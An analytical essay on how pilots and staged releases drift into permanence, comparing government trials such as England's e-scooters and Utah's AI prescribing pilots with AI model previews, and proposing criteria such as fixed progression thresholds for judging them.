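Outside observers could reduce the bias if they saw bad results as they arrived. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The four groups can publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. They could usefully publish how many stage reviews OpenAI held and how many models failed one. Those counts would reveal few secrets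 and would include the releases that never happened.

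## How trials become permanent

Bad news forces a developer to respond, but many release stages produce no clear result. If nobody has agreed which result would end a trial, it can continue until people stop thinking of it as a trial. Government trials show how this happens better than AI releases do, because governments usually have to write down an end date and give reasons for moving it.

| Trial | Began | Planned end | Main evaluations | Status |
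|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental e-scooters, England | July 2020 | November 2021 | December 2022; another due in 2026 | Still a trial, until May 2028 |
| Algorithmic video surveillance, France | May 2023 | March 2025 | January 2025 | Still an "experiment", until 2030 |
| Live facial recognition, London | August 2016 | After ten deployments, the last in February 2019 | July 2019 and February 2020 | In regular police use since 2020 |
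| Congestion charge, Stockholm | January 2006 | July 2006 | June 2006 | Switched off on time, permanent since August 2007 |
| Welfare fraud model, Amsterdam | 2023 | After about three months | 2023 | Abandoned in November 2023 |

### Why extending is easier than ending

A trial creates users who would lose something if it stopped, and suppliers who would lose income. When England's e-scooter trials were extended to May 2024, Transport for London extended its contracts with three operators so that Londoners could keep hiring scooters while it chose the next operators. People who would benefit if a trial ended, such as pedestrians who dislike scooters, are more scattered and have no contract to defend.

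Money already spent also favours continuing, both because people hate to waste it and because it reduces the costs that remain. Suppose a scheme costs 10 to set up and 2 a year to run, brings benefits worth 3 a year, and lasts five years. Before any money is spent, the scheme has an expected net loss of 5. Once a trial has paid for the setup, running the scheme for five years brings a net gain of 5. An official who correctly ignores sunk costs should then keep the scheme, even though it wasn't worth starting. To avoid this, a government can count the setup cost when it decides whether to hold the trial, or put off the most expensive purchases until after the trial.

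Extending a trial also takes less justification than ending it. An official who wants to end a trial or make it permanent has to defend a conclusion, but one who wants to extend it need only say that more evidence would help, which is nearly always true. If ending a trial would bring a minister five complaints and each extension brings one, the minister will probably extend it each time. After six extensions the minister has received more complaints than ending the trial would have brought, although extending seemed the better choice each time. The economist George Akerlof described procrastination in much this way in 1991.

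The trial label may bring legal advantages too. England's Department for Transport exempted trial e-scooters from vehicle registration, vehicle tax and the usual approval of new designs. Operators would lose those exemptions if the trials ended without a new law, so they have a reason to want the trials to continue even if there is nothing left to learn.

### England's e-scooters

The Department for Transport's *Rental e-scooter trials* (2025) gives the official reason for each of the five extensions so far.

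| Extended to | Official reason |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The pandemic had slowed the start of the trials |
| November 2022 | The department had issued new safety guidance |
| May 2024 | The department wanted to reflect on what further evidence it might need |
| May 2026 | It wanted to build on what it had learned and study changing travel patterns |
| May 2028 | It wanted to fill gaps in the evidence on safety, local conditions and the new government's goals |

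The pandemic was a good reason for a limited delay, but the later reasons could justify almost any number of extensions. The trial was meant to last 16 months and is now due to last nearly eight years.

The first national evaluation came out in December 2022, after ministers had already agreed to the first three extensions. It found that riders most often used a scooter for a trip they would otherwise have walked, which weakens the environmental case for them. Ministers had also chosen a direction by then. In mid-2022 London Councils (2022), which represents the capital's local authorities, welcomed news of planned legislation to regulate e-scooters. CiTTi Magazine's *Buckinghamshire e-scooter trials extended for further two years* reported that the extension to 2026 was partly meant to leave time for a law legalising them. In July 2025 private e-scooters were still illegal on public roads,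 and the department said that the evidence would help it decide "how to legislate". That wording suggests that the trials can now affect the details of a law more than whether one is passed.

England's rental e-scooter trials have run longer than their original question required, but they have never become an established service. Move Electric's *Rental e-scooter trials to be extended until May 2024* (2022) counted 30 trials in July 2022, and three years later Bodyshop Magazine's *Electric scooter trials extended until 2028* counted 18. The charity IAM RoadSmart accused the government of "kicking the can down the road". Operators depend on the extensions but also suffer from them because they never know how long they can stay, as Thorpe (2025) pointed out in *England extends e-scooter trials but operators face continued uncertainty*. The extensions mainly suit ministers, who don't have to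 legalise private scooters or take rental ones away. Jowell had seen British ministers use other pilots to put off awkward decisions in the same way.

### France's Olympic cameras

In May 2023 France authorised an experiment in video surveillance, prompted by the 2024 Paris Olympics. Software would analyse camera images in real time and alert staff to eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, fires, overcrowding and people entering forbidden areas. The law prohibited facial recognition and allowed the software only at large sporting, cultural and recreational events, and only until 31 March 2025.

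An independent committee reported in January 2025, before the experiment ended, and a parliamentary review, the Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), used the committee's data the next month. The police, two transport companies and the city of Cannes had used the software 47 times, with about 800 cameras, at a cost of roughly €0.9 million. It detected intrusions, overcrowding and movement in the wrong direction fairly well, but was very poor at spotting fires and people who had fallen. Its alerts led to eight interventions on the ground, or about €110,000 each, although the senators reasonably objected that an alert can help an operator even if no one is sent out.

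The senators concluded that the results were too thin to justify either keeping or dropping the system, though all four users wanted to keep it. They recommended a longer experiment in more places, partly because most of the events had lasted only two or three days and the exceptional number of police at the Olympics had left the software little to add. They praised the experiment as a genuine test, which they thought rare, and wanted no system made permanent without proof that it worked and did not harm civil liberties.

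This was a fair reading of weak evidence. But a trial will continue whatever its result if people take a poor result to mean that it was too small and a good one to mean that it succeeded.

Parliament tried to extend the experiment through a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck down the extension in April 2025 because it was unrelated to the rest of the bill. By then the experiment had lapsed. According to the Conseil d'Etat, which advises the government on legal matters and is France's highest administrative court, the government then proposed to reopen it until the end of 2027, with a new evaluation due by 30 September that year.

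The extension went into a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics, which were supposed to justify it, but the experiment would end more than two years before the Games. Guitton, Bordes and colleagues proposed in *Amendement N° CL44* to limit the experiment to the 17 days of the Games, but a parliamentary committee rejected the idea.

In July 2026, more than a year before the new evaluation was due, deputies in the Assemblée nationale adopted the government's *Amendement N° 907* (2026). It extended the experiment to 31 December 2030 and added political events and a list of exposed buildings and public places, such as tourist sites, to its scope. The government cited the senators' advice and said it would learn more from more varied use. But the senators had also asked for interim reports and legal guarantees of the evaluation committee's independence, and the amendment contained neither. It also postponed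 the next evaluation from 2027 to 2030.

Deputies supporting another amendment in the records of the Assemblée nationale wrote that it would be "incomprehensible" to give up a tool of proven usefulness while the terrorist threat remained high. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues replied that no evaluation had convincingly shown that it worked, and tried without success to keep the 2027 date. The published findings support the critics on this point, because the experiment showed that the software could do some tasks but not that it made crowds safer.

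The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). In *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net calls all this a strategy of small steps. It points out that the authorities can now approve the software for three months at a time, renewable for as long as the threat lasts. The group campaigns against the technology, but the dates are consistent with its description.

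### Facial recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police held ten trial deployments of live facial recognition between August 2016 and February 2019. Cameras scanned faces in public places and compared them with a list of people the police were looking for. Fussey and Murray (2019), two University of Essex academics, observed the last six deployments and published their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* that July.

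They were able to analyse 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 as not credible, lost four people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. They confirmed that eight of those they stopped were on the list, so only 19% of the 42 alerts proved correct. The police preferred to say that about one in 1,000 faces scanned produced a false alert. Both figures can be right because nearly everyone who walks past a camera is not on the list and sets off no alert.

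Fussey and Murray also criticised the trial itself for mixing research with ordinary policing, since officers were arresting people during the tests. They said it measured how well the technology worked more than whether it was useful enough to justify the intrusion. They thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the deployments unlawful. The police called the report negative and unbalanced.

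On 24 January 2020 the force announced it would start using the technology operationally. Its evaluation, written with the National Physical Laboratory, is dated February 2020. The force had presumably seen the results when it made the announcement, but the public could not check them before the decision.

The technology has improved a great deal since. By the force's own count, it scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and got about 2,000 alerts, ten of them false. It made 962 arrests as a result. These figures are much stronger evidence for the system than anything available in January 2020. Legal doubts persisted, and the government began consulting on specific rules for the police only in December 2025, nearly six years after the trial became routine.

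### Two trials that stopped

Stockholm charged drivers to enter and leave the city centre from 3 January to 31 July 2006, then stopped. The city had promised a referendum on whether to bring the charge back. The charge was unpopular at first, and the trial was a political compromise, because the mayor had promised before the previous election not to introduce a charge.

Jonas Eliasson, a transport economist who worked on the scheme, reviewed the evidence in *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014).

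| Period | Traffic into and out of the centre, compared with 2005 | Support for the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2005, before the trial | – | 36% |
| Spring 2006, during the trial | About 22% lower | 52% |
| September 2006, charge off | 5–10% lower | 53% in the referendum |
| From August 2007, charge on again | About 20% lower | 66% in December 2007 |

Switching the charge off helped politically, and it also gave better evidence of the charge's effect on traffic. If traffic falls when a charge begins, something else, such as higher fuel prices, may be the cause. That explanation is much less plausible if traffic rises when the charge stops and falls again when it returns. Voters had also just lived with the charge for seven months and then without it for seven weeks, so they knew what they were choosing between.

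The referendum was advisory, and most voters in the surrounding municipalities that held their own votes opposed the charge. A new centre-right government brought it back anyway and promised to spend the revenue on roads. About two billion kronor had already been spent on equipment for the trial, so voters were judging the scheme without its largest cost. The policy was probably worthwhile even with that cost included, since Eliasson had estimated that the benefits would repay it in about four years. Support kept rising after the charge became permanent, perhaps because people had seen more of its benefits or perhaps just because they had got used to it.

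*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes a pilot that the city ended because of its results. Amsterdam had built an AI model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications for investigation, hoping to investigate fewer people, find more errors and treat groups equally. An early version was biased against applicants from migrant backgrounds, and the city corrected this before trying the model on real applications in 2023. In that pilot, the model wrongly flagged too many women and Dutch nationals instead, and did no better than the city's caseworkers. Amsterdam dropped it that November, after spending about €500,000.

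The city could stop the Smart Check pilot without leaving a gap because caseworkers were still doing the job and nobody depended on the model. The caseworkers also gave the city a standard to compare the model with, and the city had said beforehand what it wanted the model to improve. When a trial replaces an existing service, going back becomes harder the longer the trial runs.

### "Preview" and "experimental"

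OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", to get feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. The company gave no end date and did not say what finding would lead it to withdraw the chatbot. By one widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months later. OpenAI began selling a $20 subscription on 1 February 2023. The words "Free Research Preview" were still at the bottom of ChatGPT's page that August, when OpenAI launched a version for large businesses.

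OpenAI learned from the preview's users and changed ChatGPT many times in response. But withdrawing it would soon have meant taking a tool away from millions of people and giving up a new business. That kind of dependence developed within weeks, compared with years for e-scooters. No published evaluation seems to have accompanied ChatGPT's change from preview to product.

Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro postponed its duty to publish a safety summary, or model card. Google released the model under that label on 25 March 2025, opened it to free users within days, and started charging developers for a preview version on 4 April. It published the six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the first release, and made the model generally available on 17 June.

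Google defended releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card by saying the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the company used limited releases to get feedback and improve a model, and that it would publish the card at general availability. This would be reasonable for a model with a few hundred testers, but anyone with a Google account could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro when Doshi said it. TechCrunch also found that an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was generally available and still had no model card, so the experimental label can't have been the whole explanation.

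If a safety report is due only at general availability, a company can delay it by continuing to call a widely used model "experimental". A better trigger would be the number of people with access, which a company can't change by renaming the release stage.

### Project Glasswing becomes a service

Anthropic also called the first phase of Glasswing a "research preview", but it had planned for access to continue. Its April 2026 announcement said that once participants' free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic expected the work to grow and last many months. It also said that other security professionals could apply to a forthcoming Cyber Verification Program if its safeguards interfered with their work.

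Project Glasswing grew quickly. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The deadline for its public report on what it had learned from the project was still a month away.

On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) lists them as Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, and Glasswing's members move to the Specialized tier. Every tier includes Anthropic's most capable models "and new models moving forward". A preview of one model had become trusted access that extends to models Anthropic has not yet built or tested. Anthropic could still withhold a particular model, but doing so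 would now be an exception to what it had told its customers.

The evidence for the change was mixed. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 software flaws. Two days after the merger, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", because finding flaws had become easier than dealing with them.

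Anthropic used both findings to support more access, arguing that the number of flaws showed the models were useful to defenders and that the remaining risk meant defenders needed more help. It is hard to think of a result, other than a member misusing the model, that would have been a reason to close the programme. But the findings did influence what Anthropic added. On 8 October it launched free, regular scans for open-source projects, with proposed patches, and a programme that sends engineers to help protect power grids and water systems. Glasswing thus resembles the soft launches that improved a product without putting its future in doubt.

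### When a trial should become permanent

A successful trial should lead to something permanent, and withdrawing a useful service just to prove it can be withdrawn would be perverse. Defenders will need good tools for as long as attackers have them, so a standing programme for vetted security teams makes more sense than a series of short previews. Repeated extensions can also be sensible, because if a technology improves as fast as facial recognition did, a government that decides early may reject something that would have worked two years later.

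Success and drift can both make a trial permanent, but the record of the decision can show which one did. In Stockholm, anyone can look up the date the charge was due to stop, the traffic figures published before the vote, and the people who chose to bring it back. England's e-scooter trials have many dates but no decision. France had its evaluation on time, then extended the experiment based on findings that its own senators considered inconclusive.

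Switching a service off is often impractical, and for security tools it could be dangerous. A developer could get some of the same evidence by giving new tools to some applicants a few months before others, as evaluators did with individual budgets in England. For Glasswing, Anthropic could then compare how many serious flaws each group had repaired, rather than found. It would also need to report how often vetted users misused the models and set a date for deciding whether each tier should continue and on what terms. If members repaired flaws much faster than similar organisations without access, and misuse was rare, that would be a good reason to make the tiers permanent.

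## How to tell an experiment from a soft launch

Stockholm published dates and traffic figures that let anyone check afterwards how its trial became permanent. Outsiders often want to judge an AI release on the day a limited stage opens, before there are results. Seven criteria can help, each based on something a developer could disclose at the start.

### The criteria

1. The developer names the decision that the stage will inform and has not yet made it. If the decision is closed, even excellent information has no value. Ettelt and Mays advise officials to check that they have "room for manoeuvre" to recommend a different policy before they commission a study of whether a pilot works.
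2. The developer states its question and its measures. Otherwise it can pick out the favourable results afterwards, or change the measure halfway, as NHS England did with the Vanguards. Ettelt and Mays add that an evaluation needs a well-defined programme that stays reasonably stable. For an AI model, the developer should at least record which version of the model and its safeguards produced each result.
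3. The developer fixes progression criteria beforehand. People who want to launch can usually find a reason to accept a disappointing result. This is harder if they have already written down that such a result would be unacceptable.
4. The participants and the length of the stage fit the harm in question. Twenty vetted companies can reveal needless refusals within two weeks, but a developer worried about emotional dependence needs ordinary users and several months.
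5. Someone other than the developer sees the data. Many large clinical trials have an independent committee that reviews the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping. An outside body needs the underlying results, because the developer chooses what goes into a summary.
6. The developer publishes the results before the next stage begins. London's police published their evaluation of facial recognition only after announcing its routine use, when criticism of the evaluation could no longer affect the decision.
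7. Stopping is practicable, and ideally happens by default. If a stage ends on a set date unless someone renews it, the people who want to continue have to make the case. Ettelt and Mays also point out that somebody has to decide what happens to a pilot's patients when it finishes. A developer whose partners have come to rely on a model faces the same problem.

Whether anyone could stop the release matters more than whether the developer publishes its results. If nobody could stop it, the stage is a soft launch even if the developer publishes everything. A stage with private results can still be an experiment, although outsiders have to take the developer's word for it. A soft launch can be the right choice, for example when a feature is low-risk and easy to withdraw, as long as the developer calls it one.

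### Progression criteria in clinical trials

Medical researchers have long experience with progression criteria. Before a large trial, they often run a small pilot to find out whether the large one is feasible, for instance whether enough patients will join and follow the treatment. In an internal pilot, the first participants also count towards the main trial, which continues if the pilot goes well. This closely resembles a staged release, because carrying on is the easy option in both.

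Avery and colleagues (2017), in *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials*, reviewed the literature on internal pilots and held a workshop with researchers, statisticians and funders. The criteria for continuing a trial varied widely but mostly concerned recruitment, adherence to its procedures and the collection of outcome data. Few reports explained in any detail how a team had decided to stop, amend or continue.

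Avery and colleagues recommended a traffic-light system instead of a single pass mark. Green means go, amber means amend the trial and continue, and red means stop. Suppose a pilot aims to recruit 100 patients in six months. The team might agree to continue unchanged if it reaches 100, add hospitals if it recruits between 60 and 99, and stop if it recruits fewer than 60.

The amber band is useful because pilots are small. If 40 out of 50 patients take a drug as directed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. With a strict pass mark of 75%, chance would play a large part in the decision. Many problems can also be fixed, and an amber result lets the team fix them rather than abandon a good trial or ignore a bad result.

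Under the CONSORT extension for pilot trials, a 2016 reporting standard, researchers should report any criteria they set in advance for judging "whether, or how, to proceed" with the main trial. The standard doesn't require them to set such criteria, but a reader who finds none in the report can at least ask why.

A pilot trial's criteria mostly concern feasibility, and researchers deal with harm to patients through separate safety rules. An AI developer would need criteria for both. For a preview like GPT-5.6's, they might look like this, with invented figures:

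| Measure | Go | Amend and test again | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time experts need to find a universal jailbreak | Over 200 hours | 40–200 hours | Under 40 hours |
| Share of test misuse that monitoring catches | Over 95% | 85–95% | Under 85% |
| Share of legitimate requests the safeguards block | Under 2% | 2–10% | Over 10% |

Under these rules, OpenAI could not have responded to the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks, which often took only hours, just by fixing them. It would have had to stop or explain publicly why the limit was wrong. The institute's testers had inside information about the safeguards, and a careful developer would also set a separate limit for such testers.

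### The European Union's rules for real-world tests

The EU's AI Act makes some of the seven criteria legal requirements. Article 60 allows a company to test a high-risk AI system on real people before putting it on the market. High-risk systems include those for screening job applicants, scoring credit and marking exams. Among the conditions are these:

- The company submits a plan that sets out the test's objectives, methods, participants and duration, and a national authority approves it. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out.
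- The test lasts no longer than necessary, and at most six months. The company can extend it by up to six months if it notifies the authority first and explains why.
- Participants give informed consent and can leave at any time, with an exception for some police uses.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- After a serious incident, the company reports it and reduces the risk immediately. If it can't, it suspends or ends the test.
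- The company tells the authority the final outcome.

These rules set strong requirements for outside oversight and for stopping. A company has to be able to reverse its system's decisions, which is more demanding than switching the system off. A time limit with one extension would also have ended England's e-scooter trials years ago.

Article 60 does not require a company to say in advance what result would count as failure. The public may not learn much about a test, since only the authorities and the European Commission can see its registration unless the company agrees to publish it. A plan can also be approved because the authority didn't respond, so an overworked authority could let a poor plan through without reading it.

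Most of the Act's provisions, including Article 60, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. The testing rules are in a different chapter from those obligations, but a postponement would still make them less important, because a company that can sell a system without meeting the main obligations has less reason to test it under supervision first.

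Article 60 would not have covered the preview of GPT-5.6 or Mythos Preview. It applies to systems intended for particular high-risk uses, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

In the United States, Utah has gone further than most governments in running staged releases of AI under contract. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can change how a rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only with the agency that regulates the industry. The office presents these agreements as controlled 12-month tests that provide evidence before any permanent change to the law. Whether to change the law permanently is therefore left open until after the test.

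In January 2026 the state agreed to the first prescribing pilot, which had a difficult start. It lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards, and the final phase has a monthly review, according to Healthesystems. Doctronic must also report to the state each month how many requests the AI accepted and refused, and what the physician decided.

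The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* reported that the board wanted the pilot shut down. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied the next day that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and that Doctronic had to demonstrate safety in this phase before the next could begin.

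Nolla Health's pilot, which runs until 5 October 2027, goes a step further than renewals because the AI issues new prescriptions. Adults in Utah can use an app to get topical treatments for acne that isn't severe. The AI chooses from approved options on the basis of photographs and answers to set questions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

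| Stage | Size | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 patients | Approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Second | 500 patients | Review prescriptions afterwards, every day |
| Third | The rest of the year | Review a sample every week |

A physician can prevent a mistake in the first stage but can only correct it in the second. In the third, many mistakes will go unreviewed. If physicians check a tenth of the prescriptions, for example, they will see about one mistake in ten.

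Each new stage reportedly begins after a set number of patients, with no error limit that would delay it. The first stage would therefore end after 100 patients even if the physician had rejected thirty of the AI's prescriptions. The safety protocol attached to the agreement contains the detailed rules and may also set an error limit. If it doesn't, the state would have to rely on officials to notice a problem and intervene.

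By the rule of three, even 100 patients without an error would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, and 500 without an error would be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%. If 10,000 people then used the app, those rates would mean up to about 300 or 60 errors. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream but not for a drug with dangerous side effects, so Utah couldn't simply copy the same stages for other medicines. Reviewing a prescription the same day also can't show how a patient's skin will react weeks later.

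The pilot is unlikely to have a perfect record. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If physicians disagreed with 4%, they would reject about four of the first 100 prescriptions, and the chance that they would reject none would be under 2%. Doctors can disagree about a treatment without either being wrong, so the pilot needs to define an error as well as limit how many are acceptable.

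Another Utah pilot, for routine renewals, has the kind of rule that the accounts of Nolla's pilot lack. DevStyler reports that physicians have to agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and on 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The 98% rule allows at most four disagreements in the first 250. The chance of meeting it depends on how often physicians would agree with the AI in the long run:

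| Long-run agreement | Chance of passing the first stage |
|---|---|
| 96% | 3% |
| 97% | 13% |
| 98% | 44% |
| 99% | 89% |

This filter stops most systems that fall clearly short and lets most good ones through. The larger second stage would catch many of the weak systems that passed by luck. An AI with Nolla's minimum figure of 96% would almost certainly fail, but choosing a new treatment is harder than renewing an old one, so a fair pass mark for Nolla might be lower.

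Nolla's pilot does better on outside scrutiny. Under the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), the company is to share data with the state and with state-vetted auditors. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah announced outside evaluators together with the new pilots. Nolla also worked with the medical board before the launch, which suggests that the state had learned from the dispute over Doctronic. But the physicians overseeing the pilot include Nolla's chief medical adviser, who has an interest in its success.

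The agreement also makes stopping the default, because Nolla's permission lapses after 12 months unless the parties extend it. Nolla can't use its terms of service to avoid liability for harm from the AI's outputs, so it has more reason to stop if something goes wrong. It also may not imply in its advertising that the state has endorsed the product, which limits how far it can use the pilot to legitimate the product.

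However, the parties can amend the safety protocol at any time if all of them sign. This lets them respond to problems, but also lets them relax a criterion that the company is about to miss. Requiring the parties to publish any such change before it takes effect would address this.

The state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions under federal law, including whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review. So someone outside the agreement might be able to stop the pilot for reasons unrelated to its results.

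### Four releases compared

The table applies the criteria to Nolla's pilot and three AI releases. "Undisclosed" means that the developer has not published the information.

| Criterion | GPT-2 | GPT-5.6 | Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | Nolla in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision named and open | Yes; OpenAI said findings could change the last step | Doubtful; OpenAI had announced general availability, but made a separate safety decision later | Yes; Anthropic set a condition and no date | Yes; whether to extend the pilot or change the law |
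| Question and measures stated | Partly; research topics, with few measures | Two questions; measures undisclosed | A general aim for safeguards; measures undisclosed in April | Physicians' review; definition of an error not reported |
| Progression criteria fixed | None disclosed | None disclosed | No numerical threshold disclosed | Patient numbers; no error limit reported |
| Participants and duration fit the harm | Fairly well; nine months, with researchers studying misuse | For needless refusals, but not for misuse | For finding software flaws, but not for testing safeguards | For common errors, but not for rare or slow harms |
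| Others see the data | Yes; four research partners | Outside testers had the model; access to preview data undisclosed | Partners and outside testers saw some of it | Yes; the state and its auditors |
| Results published before the next stage | Partly; early results in August, the rest with the release | No; they came with the release | Partly; on flaws in May, on safeguards with the release | No requirement reported |
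| Stopping practicable | Between steps, but not after publishing the weights | Yes, but release was the default | Yes; no wider release was the default | Yes; permission lapses after a year |

The four releases did worst on progression criteria. None had a published criterion that would have automatically held back the next stage, not even GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, which did well on keeping the decision open. Without such a criterion, a developer can keep the decision open and still decide afterwards what the evidence means.

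Nolla's pilot does well mainly because a second party, the state, has to consent to it. The state can ask for data, refuse an extension and insist on terms the company wouldn't have chosen. GPT-5.6 also had a second party, the White House, but no public contract recorded what the White House could ask for or when it could object.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI companies, because an acne treatment is much easier to test than a general-purpose model. Nolla's AI has a fixed list of possible outputs, and a doctor can check each one, whereas nobody could list everything GPT-5.6 might do for its users. That is a good reason to expect more complicated criteria from OpenAI, but it also makes it riskier to decide what counts as acceptable after seeing the results.

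### Objections to fixed thresholds

Some risks may be too poorly understood for anyone to set a sensible threshold. Ziosi and colleagues find that there is no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI, that most standards for managing AI risk predate such models, and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature. A developer that set a threshold now might withhold a safe model or, worse, feel reassured about a dangerous one.

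This is a strong argument against treating a threshold as a scientific fact. But a developer that launches a model has judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it wrote down a number. If it knows too little to say which result would be bad, it can't justify calling the safeguards sufficient. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it identifies and analyses particular risks. It can call the criteria provisional and revise them for the next model.

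A developer can decide in advance how it will respond to unforeseen harms, even without setting a numerical threshold. It could promise to pause expansion after any serious incident of a new kind until an outside reviewer has examined the incident. The EU rules similarly require a company to suspend a test if it can't quickly reduce the risk. The developer could also promise to block a launch over concerns it can't measure, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update.

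Developers can also game a threshold by choosing an easy one, training the model on the test, or repeating the test until the model passes. In the renewals pilot, an AI with 97% long-run agreement has a 13% chance of passing the first stage. If the company could try five times with new patients and count only its best attempt, that chance would rise to about 50%. A doctor who sees the AI's suggestion first may also be inclined to accept it, and a doctor who works for the company has another reason to accept it.

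Better design can prevent much of this. Reviewers could write their own prescription before seeing the AI's, and an outside body could keep some test cases secret. The developer could agree in advance how many attempts it may make and publish all of them. Several measures are harder to game than one, since a company that loosens its safeguards to reduce needless refusals will usually catch less misuse. Companies may still hedge their criteria, as Jowell expected government departments to do, but critics can at least see a vague or easy criterion and object to it before the stage begins.

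Publishing a release threshold would give attackers almost no help, though publishing some other details would. If a company announced that it bans an account after five suspicious requests, criminals would stop at four. But knowing that a developer will delay a launch if experts can defeat a model's safeguards within 40 hours doesn't show an attacker how to defeat them. OpenAI has already published a fact more useful to attackers, that its monitoring missed about a fifth of the high-risk cyber test cases for GPT-5.6.

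When a criterion is sensitive, a developer can deposit it with an outside body, such as the groups that now assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of its criteria before the stage begins. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but changing even one word would produce a different string. If the developer later releases the criteria or shows them to an auditor, anyone who has them can recalculate the hash and confirm that they haven't changed.
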